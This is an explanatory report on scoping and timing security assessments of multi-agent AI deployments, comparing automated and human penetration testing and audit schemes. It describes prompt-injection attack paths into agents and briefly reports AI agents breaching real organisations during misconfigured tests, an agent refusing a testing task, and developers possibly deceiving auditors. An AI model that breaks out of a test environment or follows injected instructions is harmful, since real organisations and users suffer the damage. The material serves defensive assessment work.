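People and programs missed different flaws. Eight professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS could not operate the interface properly, so it reported minor faults in the same product and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They conclude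 that it had more trouble recognising where to look than carrying out the attack.

The sample was too small for firm statistics, and the university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Other AI agents did much worse in the same study, sometimes with the same underlying model. Codex finished in under 20 minutes, and Claude Code refused the task. A buyer therefore can't judge the claim "We tested it with AI" without knowing which system did the testing.

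Competitions allow larger samples, but they use prepared puzzles. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a 72-hour event with 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 per cent. The top AI teams were several times faster than the top human teams, but the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, and the AI teams left three of the 36 challenges unsolved. Automation therefore helps a company more if its alternative is an inexperienced tester than if it can hire an expert.

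Success on separate puzzles also doesn't guarantee a successful complete attack. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) reports on a review of 111 studies, mostly in laboratories. Agents handled individual steps well but lost track of passwords, machines and permissions between steps. On one benchmark, success over the whole chain was 31 per cent. The review's most impressive system, Incalmo, reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory environments. When Lin and colleagues tried Incalmo on the university network, it stalled during early exploration and found nothing.

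These comparisons all concern ordinary computer systems. They suggest that a program could help a lot with testing the web servers and databases around B's agents, where flaws are often of familiar types. They are weaker evidence that a program could help find ways to persuade an agent to pay a false refund.

### Many attempts with few ideas

Programs that attack agents with text have a different weakness: they tend to repeat whatever worked before. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, a testing system that can either refine successful attacks or look for new ones. When it only refined successful attacks, 45.5 per cent of its attacks succeeded and it found 24 different vulnerabilities. When it only looked for new attacks, 40 per cent succeeded, but it found 81 different vulnerabilities.

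Developers have the same problem with their own tools. When OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow class of strategies. Google now rewards its attacker for new techniques but not for new wordings.

Changing a model to resist a narrow set of attacks can also make it more vulnerable to others. In an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, researchers trained a model to resist machine-generated attacks, most of which followed two templates. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. If B's owner changes an agent's training or instructions after an automated test, the retest should include attacks unlike the ones that prompted the change.

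Human testers also have habits, but these differ from person to person. Lin's professionals found 49 different flaws in total, and apart from two that most of them found, nearly every flaw was found by only one or two people. Running one program ten times can add some variety through chance, as it did for Strix, but it doesn't replace testers with different backgrounds.

Results also depend on how much computing the tester uses, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of that. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that, including training, one attempt with their attacker uses 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rivals. They therefore compare attackers using equal amounts of computing. A limit on steps can matter just as much. In Erdem's study, 23 of GPT-4o-mini's runs ended because they reached the 25-step limit, and some of them might have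 fully succeeded with a higher limit.

A faster model may not save much time. In Erdem's runs, the models' processing typically took 5 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Most of the rest was spent waiting for scanning tools to finish.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

A person or a program has to judge every attempt, and judging errors that hardly matter in a small test can overwhelm the results of a large one. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts on B's agents, and 50 succeed. Its automated judge catches all 50 but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless results, which adds about 100 false alarms. Two-thirds of the reported successes are therefore wrong. Reading all 150 cases at ten minutes each takes the tester 25 hours, or about three tester-days.

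Penetration testers already spend time checking AI-generated findings by hand. In the Pentest-Tools.com survey, 27 per cent of those who used AI to generate findings said more than a quarter of those findings needed significant manual checking. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* reports that one respondent described a tool that produced 300 findings, 250 of which turned out to be junk after two days of sorting.

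The work of reading machine-generated security reports can fall on people who never bought the tool that produced them. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), the volunteers behind cURL, a widely used networking program, stopped paying rewards for security reports in early 2026 after receiving too many machine-generated ones. Such reports have since become much better, but the project has no less to read and now spends hours a day on good ones.

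A language model can be a poor judge of test results. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can invent results or exaggerate their severity, and their software lets a person overrule them. In their own case study, the same model wrote the attacks and judged them. The review of 111 studies advises against this, because a model that mistakes a plausible output for success may repeat the mistake when it judges. ARTEMIS, for example, received a "200 OK" response and reported that it had logged in with default passwords, but the server had only sent it back to the login page.

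Errors that make a system look safe are more dangerous. During Erdem's experiment, Claude's provider was overloaded and 91 requests failed. An early draft of the paper counted these failures as refusals and reported that Claude had refused 42 per cent of the time. Erdem found the mistake by reading the full logs. In an assessment of B, the same mistake would make an afternoon's outage look like evidence that the agents resist attack.

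Judges do better when they have something definite to check. Conde and colleagues gave language models 50 findings that experts had sorted into real and false, along with a list of the known flaws. The best model made about one error per round. B's assessors won't have such a list, but they can write a program that checks whether a refund left the test account or whether one client's marked record appeared in another client's chat. Writing those checks takes time before the first attack. Damianakis and Psounis could skip this step only because their benchmarks came with checkers. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco found it helped more to tell a model to make each claim checkable and then check it than to tell it to be careful.

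A program can confirm that a payment went through, but it needs a rule to determine whether the payment was wrong. Respondents in the survey named business logic, the rules by which a company operates, as the biggest limitation of AI testing tools. Their examples include a coupon that should work only once per customer and a shopping cart that gives goods away when someone enters a negative quantity. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting tools are getting uncomfortably good* (2026) describes Shannon, a tool that broke into test applications and supplied screenshots as proof but did not cover flaws of this kind.

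Deployment A's agent might refund an order that the customer has already returned for store credit, and every tool call would look normal. Only someone who knows that the shop never gives both would recognise the loss, so the shop's staff need to spend some time with the testers, however good the testing software is.

Judging severity takes similar knowledge. Hacktron, a company that sells an AI testing tool, ran it on an open-source application and then checked the findings by hand. Of the 31 findings, 27 were real, but the tool had rated 20 as critical or high and only six were that severe. This is a vendor's account of its own product, though the severity result is unfavorable to the product.

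### Checking the test environment

An automated attacker may keep going, at thousands of attempts an hour, when an unfamiliar company's name appears on the screen, whereas a person who noticed it would probably stop and ask. Someone therefore has to make sure beforehand that the attacker can't reach anything real.

Serious failures of this kind happened in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July. Also in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The research organisation METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the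 attack. Both companies specialise in AI and test it constantly, so a firm building its first test environment in a hurry shouldn't assume it will do better.

B's test copy could go wrong in more ordinary ways. It might still hold a working key to the payment provider, or send its replies to real customers. Before the first attack, the assessors should:

- replace every credential with one that works only in the test environment
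- confirm from inside the copy that connections to outside systems fail
- check that emails, payments and calendar invitations end up in test accounts
- try the emergency stop while an agent is running
- record the starting state, so that they can prove afterwards that they have restored it

The last check also protects the results. One of the scanning tools in Erdem's study kept its findings between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs started with results from an earlier run. Erdem estimates that this shortened each run by only a few seconds. In B, a hostile note left in an agent's memory could make the next attack succeed for the wrong reason.

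Someone may have to supervise an automated test while it runs. Lin and colleagues had a researcher watch every agent session, ready to end it, while a member of the university's IT department monitored the network. No agent went outside the permitted area. The $18 an hour for the cheaper version of ARTEMIS covers the language models but not the time of those two people.

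## How existing schemes set the length

Some audit and testing schemes specify how long the work should take, but they base the starting length on different things. ISO/IEC 42006 uses the number of people who work with AI. The EU's rules for testing banks use the time a realistic attack takes, and a 2026 proposal for auditing AI developers uses the amount the auditor must verify independently. None of them bases the starting length on agents, tools or tenants.

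### Counting people

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, has a compulsory annex on audit time. NABCB, India's accreditation board for such bodies, quotes the main clauses in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The standard's final draft (ISO, 2025) counts the people under the organisation's control who take part in the AI life cycle, from design to daily operation.

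The audit firm Sensiba has published a summary of the table that turns this headcount into auditor-days. The length also depends on the organisation's role. An AI producer is responsible for the whole life cycle of a product that uses AI, and some organisations have several roles at once. These are five of the eight rows:

| People in scope | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
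|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 11–15 | 6 days | 4 days | 8 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 66–85 | 11 days | 7.5 days | 15 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

The number of audit days grows much more slowly than the headcount, roughly with its cube root. A producer with 80 people gets 11 days, just over twice as many as a producer with ten. This is probably because 80 people can follow the same procedures as ten, so the auditors can interview some of them and check a sample of their records. In an AI agent, by contrast, the number of tool pairs grows faster than the number of tools.

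Sensiba counts contractors, outside suppliers and part-time workers, converting their hours into full-time posts. It also counts support staff, such as the IT and security teams that maintain the systems. A producer that counted its 12 employees but forgot four full-time contractors would expect 6 days instead of 7, although its agents would be the same.

The table gives only the starting point. The certification body NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, scores four further matters and changes the base time by a percentage for each:

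- whether the organisation works in a regulated sector or needs stricter governance
- how complex its AI systems are
- whether it uses them for sensitive or high-risk purposes
- how much it depends on third parties

The published ISO standard has five pages of rules on audit time and nine pages of worked examples, which suggests that the adjustments need some explaining.

Once a certification body has calculated the total number of audit days, it can divide them among its auditors but can't reduce them. The total has to leave enough time for writing the report and for team discussion. If the organisation fails to meet a requirement, the auditors schedule extra time to evaluate the correction. The certification body must also record the audit's length and the reasons for it, so a client can ask why its audit takes 6 days.

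NABCB also quotes a rule that bars certification bodies from selling preparation that later shortens the audit. The body may hold a preliminary meeting to settle the scope and check that the client is ready, but it may not run a practice audit and then use it to justify fewer days. The rule protects the auditors' independence. By contrast, a security test can reasonably be shorter if the same testers have worked on the deployment before, because they already know how it is laid out.

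Clients should ask whether a quotation counts technical experts' time. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, excludes it from the length of the audit, while the figures in ISO/IEC 42006 cover both the audit team and any technical experts on site. For a team of one auditor and one AI engineer, the same total could therefore mean the auditor's time alone or the time of both.

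### Twelve people, six days

Suppose a company with 12 people in scope builds and runs its own agents, and counts as a producer. Its certification audit starts at 6 auditor-days whether it runs deployment A or deployment B, which has 24 times as many source-to-tool paths.

Adjustments could give B more time, since it is more complex and serves 30 other firms, but even a 50% increase would bring it to only 9 days. The company's role can matter just as much. A shop that bought its agent from a supplier might count as a user and start at 4 days, while a company that both builds and uses agents might have several roles and start at 8.

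Starting both deployments at 6 days is reasonable for a management audit. Under the clauses NABCB quotes, auditors determine whether the management system is effective, whether the organisation used its risk assessment to identify the controls it needs, and whether it met its own objectives. At B, an auditor might ask who approves a new tool, read the records of the last three approvals, and check whether anyone fixed the faults found in the last security test. The auditor would ask the same people the same questions if B had five tools instead of 40.

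A good audit could still find something important about B. The standard requires the risk assessment to cover facilities that the organisation shares with others, such as databases and IT systems. If B's risk assessment left out the four data stores that its client firms share, the auditors should notice. But they wouldn't need to test whether a hostile note in one of those stores can make an agent reveal another client's records, so the 6 days don't indicate how long that test would take.

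ISO treats the two kinds of work as separate. In its introduction to the standard, it explains that a separate scheme for certifying products, processes and services can use a management-system certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. B's product assessors could use the certificate to avoid checking again that the company has a procedure for approving tools, but they would still have to assess the product.

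Under the audit rules, when a client performs the same activity at several sites, the certification body may visit a sample of them if it documents its reasons. ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that sampling isn't appropriate where the sites do different things. B's assessors can likewise test a few client firms from each tenant class.

### Twelve weeks for a bank

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on how financial firms withstand IT failures and attacks, requires some of them to undergo threat-led penetration testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. A threat-led test imitates a targeted attack on a whole institution, including its staff and procedures, and takes place on live systems. An ordinary penetration test often examines a single system in isolation.

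The test has four main steps:

1. The institution chooses which of its critical or important functions to include. A small control team runs the test from inside and keeps it secret from other staff.
2. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the institution and where it is exposed. This typically takes about four weeks.
3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks.
4. The testers and the institution's defenders replay the attack together and discuss what else could have happened.

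Article 11, in the copy published by Springlex (2025), requires the active phase to last at least 12 weeks in all cases. The phase must also be proportionate to the scope of the test and to the scale, activity, complexity and number of the institutions and IT suppliers involved. The testers can run several attack scenarios one after another or at the same time. The phase can end only when the testers, the control team, the threat intelligence provider and the authority's test managers all agree.

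The Commission set the minimum because testers need time to go through every phase of a realistic attack and reach their "flags", which are targets agreed in advance. They collect information about the institution, prepare and launch an attack, take over a system, move from there to more valuable ones, and finally reach the target. The 12-week figure comes from experience with TIBER-EU, the testing framework on which the regulation is based. It is therefore an informed judgement about what has worked in practice, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of, say, six-week and 12-week tests would be.

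Secrecy probably explains part of the length. The Commission wants the test to be covert because security staff who knew about it would be more alert. Testers who have to avoid notice can't try 500 passwords in an afternoon. The testers of A or B would normally work openly on a copy of the system, with accounts and diagrams from the owner, so they would need much less time for the same attack. The regulation allows for such differences by including the information the institution supplies among the factors that determine the length.

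Even 12 weeks may not be enough to get past every defence. If the testers get stuck, the control team can, with the authority's agreement, give them a "leg-up", such as a piece of information or access to an internal network, so that they can find out what an attacker would do next. B's testers could use the same method if they failed to hijack the web chat agent in three days. The company could let them write that agent's messages, to test whether the other seven agents would follow malicious instructions from it. The report would need to say that the testers had this help.

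A longer test on live systems also carries more risk. The European Commission mentions crashes, damage to critical systems, and the loss or disclosure of data. Supervision also takes time, since it involves weekly updates throughout the test and preferably at least two test managers from the authority. For these reasons, the Commission restricts the tests to institutions where they are justified, and the authorities can exempt even a bank that meets the size criteria. A small online shop, like the one that owns A, would gain little from such a scheme.

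The 12 weeks are calendar time, so they can't be compared directly with auditor-days. One tester working full time for 12 weeks would spend 60 tester-days, and a team of three would spend 180. Even 60 is six times the ten tester-days that many buyers of an agent assessment have in mind.

The number of institutions in a test is the closest equivalent in any of these schemes to the number of tenants. If several of B's clients were banks, and B's agents supported one of their critical functions, a threat-led test might include B as an IT supplier. The regulation also allows pooled tests, in which several institutions take part and one coordinates. A pooled test may need more than 12 weeks because there are more people to consult and more systems to protect.

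But a threat-led test could meet its goal and still provide little evidence about most of B's 240 source-to-tool paths. Suppose one flag is a client's payment records. The testers might reach it through a calendar invitation in the second week, spend the remaining ten weeks on other flags, and never send a hostile file through web chat. They would have shown convincingly what a determined attacker can do. A company that wants each path tested has to ask for that separately, however long the test is.

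### How much the auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Each level reflects how confident the auditors are in their conclusions. At the lowest level, they accept much of what the company tells them, and at the highest, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

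| Level | Time | Access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | In three weeks, with this access, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
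| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the system's internals; safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
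| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

An audit of the same company could take three weeks or three years, depending on what the auditors have to verify for themselves. A larger company would presumably take longer to audit at the same level of verification, but size doesn't determine the level. Brundage and colleagues suggest choosing it by weighing the cost of the audit against the harm a wrong conclusion could do.

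More time alone also isn't enough to reach a higher level. An auditor who could use a model only through its programming interface could test it for a year and still not know whether the company follows its own release procedure, because finding out requires reading the decision records and talking to staff. Similarly, B's testers could attack through the web chat window for months without learning which credentials the billing agent holds.

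The example conclusion for AAL-1 is a good model for a short assessment of an agent deployment. It gives the length of the evaluation and the kind of access, and it claims only that the auditors found no evidence of one specific ability. A report on A could say that in two weeks, working through email and web pages on a test copy, the testers did not get the agent to issue a refund the customer wasn't owed. The sentence would be much less useful without the time and the access, because a reader couldn't tell whether the testers had tried for an hour or two weeks.

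At AAL-2, auditors also verify that the system they examined is the one the company runs, a check many buyers would take for granted. In B's case, this means comparing the test copy with the live deployment to confirm that the agents have the same models, instructions and permissions. If an administrator gave the live billing agent an extra permission last week, the testers may have spent ten days testing a safer system than the one clients use.

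Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, that AAL-2 costs about $1 million or more, and that the two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates loose and very uncertain. The figures are for auditing a frontier developer, so they aren't much help to someone with a budget for A or B.

The levels are a proposal that nobody is required to follow. In January 2026, the paper described only AAL-1 as achievable immediately. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if enough investment arrived soon. The durations are based on the contributors' judgement and on practices in other industries, so they aren't evidence that an auditor needs exactly that long to find a given kind of problem. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems,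 such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit from more demand for long audits. But people who do this work also know what they failed to check when they had only a few weeks.

### The time that a developer grants

Outside evaluators of frontier models usually can't choose how much time they have. According to Brundage and colleagues, most of them work from public information and publicly available products. Those with more access typically get it through individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely learns the terms. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

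Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and say that some very recent assessments have reached it. The best outside assessments therefore probably last between a few weeks and a few months. That range is evidence of what developers have agreed to, not of how long the work needs. If every developer allowed three weeks, that would become normal even if evaluators couldn't find the serious faults in that time.

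The timing of access can matter as much as the number of days. UK AISI, for example, couldn't verify GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards. B's owner could have a similar problem if ten days of testing ended the day before launch. If the testers found a serious fault on the ninth day, nobody would have time to repair it and test again.

### If B doubled in size

A simple way to compare the schemes is to imagine that B's owner doubles the number of agents and gives each twice as many tools, without hiring anyone. The table assumes that each scheme applies, although a company like B might fall under none of them.

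| Scheme | What makes the work longer | Effect of doubling B's agents and tools |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | More people in scope, several roles, then adjustments | Same starting time; perhaps a higher adjustment for complexity |
| Threat-led testing under DORA | Wider scope, greater complexity, more institutions and suppliers | Same minimum of 12 weeks; perhaps a longer test |
| AI Assurance Levels | More for the auditors to verify independently | Same level; probably more work within it |

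If the new agents don't share tools, the doubled B would have four times as many distinct tools, and therefore four times as many source-to-tool paths. Its 16 agents, with 20 tools each, would have 6,080 ordered pairs of tools within agents, up from 720. All three schemes let someone who notices this add time, but none gives a formula for how much.

The ISO procedure would still work well with a unit other than the number of employees. A testing firm could start from the number of paths or tenant classes, publish its adjustments for write access or poor documentation, and record its reasons for the total. It could also adopt the rule against cutting the total afterwards. A client that wants to pay for fewer days would then have to accept a narrower scope or a weaker claim.

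## Estimating the length for a given deployment

A testing firm can estimate the length of an agent assessment by counting the deployment's paths, links and shared stores, multiplying each count by a rate in tester-days, and adding the results. The rates used here for deployments A and B are assumptions, not measurements. They are useful mainly for finding which parts of a deployment take the most time to assess, and a firm with its own records should use rates from those instead.

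### Seven steps

1. Write down the claim that the assessment should support.
2. Count the agents, source-to-tool paths, agent links and shared stores that matter for that claim.
3. Group items that work in the same way, so that the testers can examine one thoroughly and check the others briefly.
4. Rank the paths by how much harm a hijack could do.
5. Assign a number of tester-days to each kind of item.
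6. Add the fixed work, which every assessment needs whatever its size, and time for reporting and retesting.
7. Convert the tester-days to calendar time.

The claim comes first because it determines how much work each path needs. Suppose both owners want to say that skilled testers reviewed every agent, spent half a day trying to hijack it along each high-risk path, and briefly tried every other path. To say instead that attacks succeed less than 0.5 per cent of the time on each path, they would need 598 failed attempts per path, and the estimate would have to allow more time for each one.

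A path is high-risk if a hijack could move money, reveal private data or cause damage that is hard to undo. Three of A's ten paths are high-risk. Two lead to the refund tool, one from email and one from web pages. The third leads from email to the reply tool, which could reveal private data because an attacker who writes to the shop automatically receives the agent's reply. Suppose ten of B's 40 tools can do serious harm. All six untrusted sources can reach them, so 60 of B's 240 paths are high-risk.

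| Work | Assumed rate in tester-days | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, accounts and test copy | 5 in total | 5 | 5 |
| Review of each agent | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| High-risk paths | 0.5 each | 1.5 | 30 |
| Other paths | 0.1 each | 0.7 | 18 |
| Links between agents | 0.5 each | 0 | 6 |
| Shared stores | 1.5 each | 0 | 6 |
| Reporting and retesting | 15% of the above | 1.2 | 11 |
| **Total** | | **about 9** | **about 84** |

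Three testers could finish B in 28 working days if the work divides evenly. A ten-day assessment of B would provide 12 per cent of the estimated time. It would end before the testers had finished the fixed work and the agent reviews, which together take 13 days.

Half a day is a modest allowance for each high-risk path. A tester who spends seven minutes on each attempt can make 34 in four hours. That gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success only if attacks work at least 8.5 per cent of the time. A program could make 598 attempts in the same four hours if each took no more than 24 seconds, and it could run overnight if they took longer. Each of the other paths gets 48 minutes, which is enough for about seven attempts by hand.

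### Which assumptions matter most

A's estimate depends mainly on the fixed work, which takes up five of its nine days, and B's depends mainly on the paths.

| Change to the assumptions | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 84 |
| Half the time on every path | 8 | 56 |
| Twice the time on every path | 12 | 139 |
| Ten days of fixed work instead of five | 15 | 90 |
| Half of all paths high-risk | 10 | 112 |

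A's owner can best improve the estimate by asking how long it will take to give the testers accounts and a working copy. B's owner should ask the testers how long they normally spend on one path, because if their answer is off by a factor of two, the total changes by weeks.

The ranking also affects the estimate, because each path that the assessors move from ordinary to high-risk adds almost half a tester-day. This hardly matters for A, but in B one more dangerous tool creates six more high-risk paths and adds nearly three tester-days. A testing firm that charges by the day benefits from calling more tools dangerous, and an owner with a tight budget benefits from calling fewer, so they should agree on the list of dangerous tools before they discuss the price.

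The table for B treats every path as separate. Grouping can reduce the total if some paths share the same model, kind of source and controls. For example, the 60 high-risk paths might form 20 groups of three. The testers could spend half a day on one path in each group and 0.1 days (48 minutes) on each of the other two, which would take 14 days instead of 30 and reduce the total to about 66 days. They would also have to confirm that the paths in each group are alike, and 48 minutes may not be enough to notice that one path skips a check the others go through.

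The estimate of 1.5 days per shared store already treats the 30 clients as one group, because it assumes that one mechanism separates them all. If the clients fell into three tenant classes and the testers examined each class in each store, the stores would need 18 days instead of six, bringing the total estimate to about 98 days.

### Limiting what each source can reach

B's owner can shorten the assessment more by changing the deployment than by negotiating over rates. If each untrusted source could influence only ten tools instead of all 40, B would have 60 paths. If a quarter of them were still high-risk, there would be 15 high-risk paths, and the estimate at the original rates would fall from 84 tester-days to about 43.

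Limiting only calendar invitations and shared documents, which leaves 180 paths, would still reduce the estimate to about 70 tester-days.

One way to limit a source is to restrict what one agent can pass to another. The scheduling agent might send the billing agent only a date, a time and a customer number, in fields that accept nothing else. An attacker could still put a false date in a calendar invitation, but couldn't pass on a paragraph of instructions. Another way is to deny the agent that reads uploaded files access to a shared store that the billing agent reads.

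The 43 days still include six for the links and six for the shared stores, because the testers need to confirm that the restrictions work. A single free-text field called "notes" could reconnect a source to all 40 tools, and the assessors would then have to go back to the longer list.

These changes may remove features that some of B's clients want, such as an agent that can read an uploaded invoice and issue a refund without involving anyone else. A company that allows this has to keep the path. But if an engineer can remove the unnecessary paths in a week or two, the company saves about 41 tester-days on the first assessment and some of that time on every later one.

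### What should make an assessment longer

The number of agents is a poor basis for the price, as two ways of expanding B show. In both, the company doubles the agents to 16 and the links to 24.

If the new agents use the same 40 tools as the old ones, B still has 240 paths, and the estimate rises from 84 tester-days to about 100. But if each agent gets 20 tools of its own, B has 320 distinct tools and 1,920 paths. If a quarter of those paths are high-risk, the estimate is about 487 tester-days, nearly five times as long for the same number of agents.

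Adding tenants can affect the length of an assessment just as unevenly. Growing from 30 client firms to 300 adds almost no work if they all belong to one tenant class, but one new client with a custom integration might add a tenant class, a tool and six paths to assess.

The length of an assessment should therefore depend more on how many high-risk paths outsiders can reach, and how many different mechanisms protect those paths, than on raw counts.

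The formula is less useful at 1,920 paths, where it estimates 487 tester-days, because nobody should spend that long repeating similar tests. Grouping is an optional refinement for smaller deployments, but it is necessary at this size. The owner should probably also ask why so many outsiders can influence so many tools.

### Published models of effort

Other fields have formulas for this kind of estimate. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) estimates how long people would take to work out a company's business rules by reading its software. It assumes they read 100 lines of code an hour and multiplies the hours by 1.8, because the work needs a developer, a business analyst, a tester and an expert in the business. It then adds 18 per cent for analysis (at least 12 hours) and 13 per cent for putting the results together (at least eight hours).

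A program of 1,000 lines would take 18 hours of basic work and 20 hours of additions, or 38 hours in total. A program of 10,000 lines would take about 236 hours. Ten times as much code needs only about six times as many hours, because the minimums make up a large share of the smaller job's hours. The same happens with A and B, where 24 times as many paths need about nine times as many tester-days.

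That similarity supports estimating the length as a fixed part plus a part that grows with size. It doesn't show whether half a day is the right time for a path, because reading Java code and attacking an agent are different jobs.

*VulnBot* (2025) gives an average of about ten days for an ordinary penetration test, with four to six of those days often spent gathering information about the target (reconnaissance). A's estimate is similar, at nine days in total, six of them before the first attack. But *VulnBot* takes its figures from earlier publications, and an average over tests of websites and company networks is only a rough check on an estimate for an agent that pays refunds.

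Scoping worksheets are less useful for calculating how long an assessment will take. The template in devansh's playbook has entries for the start date, end date, report delivery and retesting period. It also covers testing windows and limits on how fast testers may send requests, both of which affect the schedule, but the person filling it in has to work out the number of days.

Vendors' rules of thumb also need checking. A co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes in a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99 per cent confidence, a failure that happens 0.01 per cent of the time. If every prompt has the same chance of causing the failure, 10,000 prompts give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. Reaching 99.99 per cent takes about 92,000 prompts, so a buyer who relied on the published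 figure would plan for about a ninth of the prompts needed.

### Hours from real assessments

In early 2025, a pilot by the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, counting the staff of both organisations, and a few needed hundreds of hours.

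At eight hours a day, 50 to 100 hours is about six to 12 days, so A's estimate of nine days falls within that range. The match is weak evidence, though, because the work was different. Only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent's steps. Most deployers cared above all about accuracy, and few tests concerned attacks by outsiders.

The pilot's hours may also be too low for the applications it did test. AI Verify Foundation reports that the pairs spent so long deciding what and how to test that they had limited time to run the tests, so most used only a few hundred test cases. A buyer who treats these hours as a standard would limit the assessment to what fitted into a short pilot.

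One of the pilot's applications is closer to deployment A. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), the testing firm Resaro examined an assistant that helps bank staff investigate suspected money laundering. The assistant included a chatbot that chose among several analytical tools. Resaro spent about 120 hours, or 15 tester-days, on the assessment, and the developer, Tookitaki, spent another 30 hours setting up the environment and preparing data and documents.

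Resaro's 15 days exceed the estimate for A, but they covered a summary writer as well as the chatbot. The testers used 400 samples for the summaries and 300 questions for the chatbot, including some that asked for forbidden data. They were checking facts and testing whether employees could misuse the assistant. The case study doesn't describe hostile documents from outsiders, so the hours can't confirm the rate for a source-to-tool path.

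A much longer example comes from the job site JobStreet, which uses a language model to tell candidates how well they fit a vacancy. The AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* divides the work of the testing firm AIDX, in 2026, as follows:

| Work by AIDX | Workdays |
|---|---|
| Understanding the application and its inputs | 10 |
| Agreeing on which industries to test | 2 |
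| Creating fictitious candidates | 3 |
| Building the test sets | 15 |
| Analysing results and drafting the report | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** |

JobStreet's owner, SEEK, spent four more days on a test environment and code to imitate real use. The application gives advice and takes no actions, so an estimate based on tools and paths would have predicted a very short assessment. Much of the 40 days went into questions that the formula for A and B doesn't cover, such as whether the advice changes with a candidate's race or gender. AIDX made about 5,000 profiles for those tests alone. An owner who wants accuracy and fairness tested as well as security needs to allow more time.

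The breakdown also suggests some of the assumed rates are too low. AIDX needed 12 days to understand the application and settle the scope, while the estimate allows five fixed days plus one per agent. With 12 fixed days, A would need about 17 tester-days and B about 92. AIDX also spent a quarter of its time on analysis and the report, although part of that analysis would count as path testing in A and B. If reporting and retesting took a quarter of the total, A would need about 11 days and B about 97.

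None of these models or records validates the assumed rates. They make a total of one to three weeks look plausible for a small deployment, but they can't be used to check the estimate for B, which has more agents, links and tenants than any of the systems they describe.

Singapore may produce better comparisons. Its pilot became a permanent scheme in July 2025, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) asks participants to publish each party's resources and effort. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* for 2026 lists tests of agents for financial accounting and hiring. The records would need to give hours for each path or link, not just for each project, to be useful for estimates like these.

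A testing firm can record how long each item takes and revise the estimate during the assessment. If B's first ten high-risk paths take eight days instead of five, the rate is 0.8 days per path, and the estimate for the whole deployment rises from 84 days to about 105. The testers should choose ten typical paths, because starting with the ten hardest would make the new estimate too high.

### What changes the rates

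Access to logs may affect the time each path takes more than anything else. A tester who can see every tool call knows immediately whether an attack failed because the agent ignored it, a filter removed it or the payment system refused the refund. Without the logs, the tester has to guess, and may spend an hour rewriting an email that the agent never received. In four of the pilot's 17 cases, testers had difficulty because they couldn't trace what happened inside the application. AI Verify Foundation now says the ability to log and trace an agent's actions is required from the first day.

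Knowing how the agents pass work to one another also helps testers choose their attacks. One of the pilot's applications was CheckMate, which uses several automated steps to check whether a message is a scam. The testing firm Advai knew what each step passed to the next and used this to refine its attacks.

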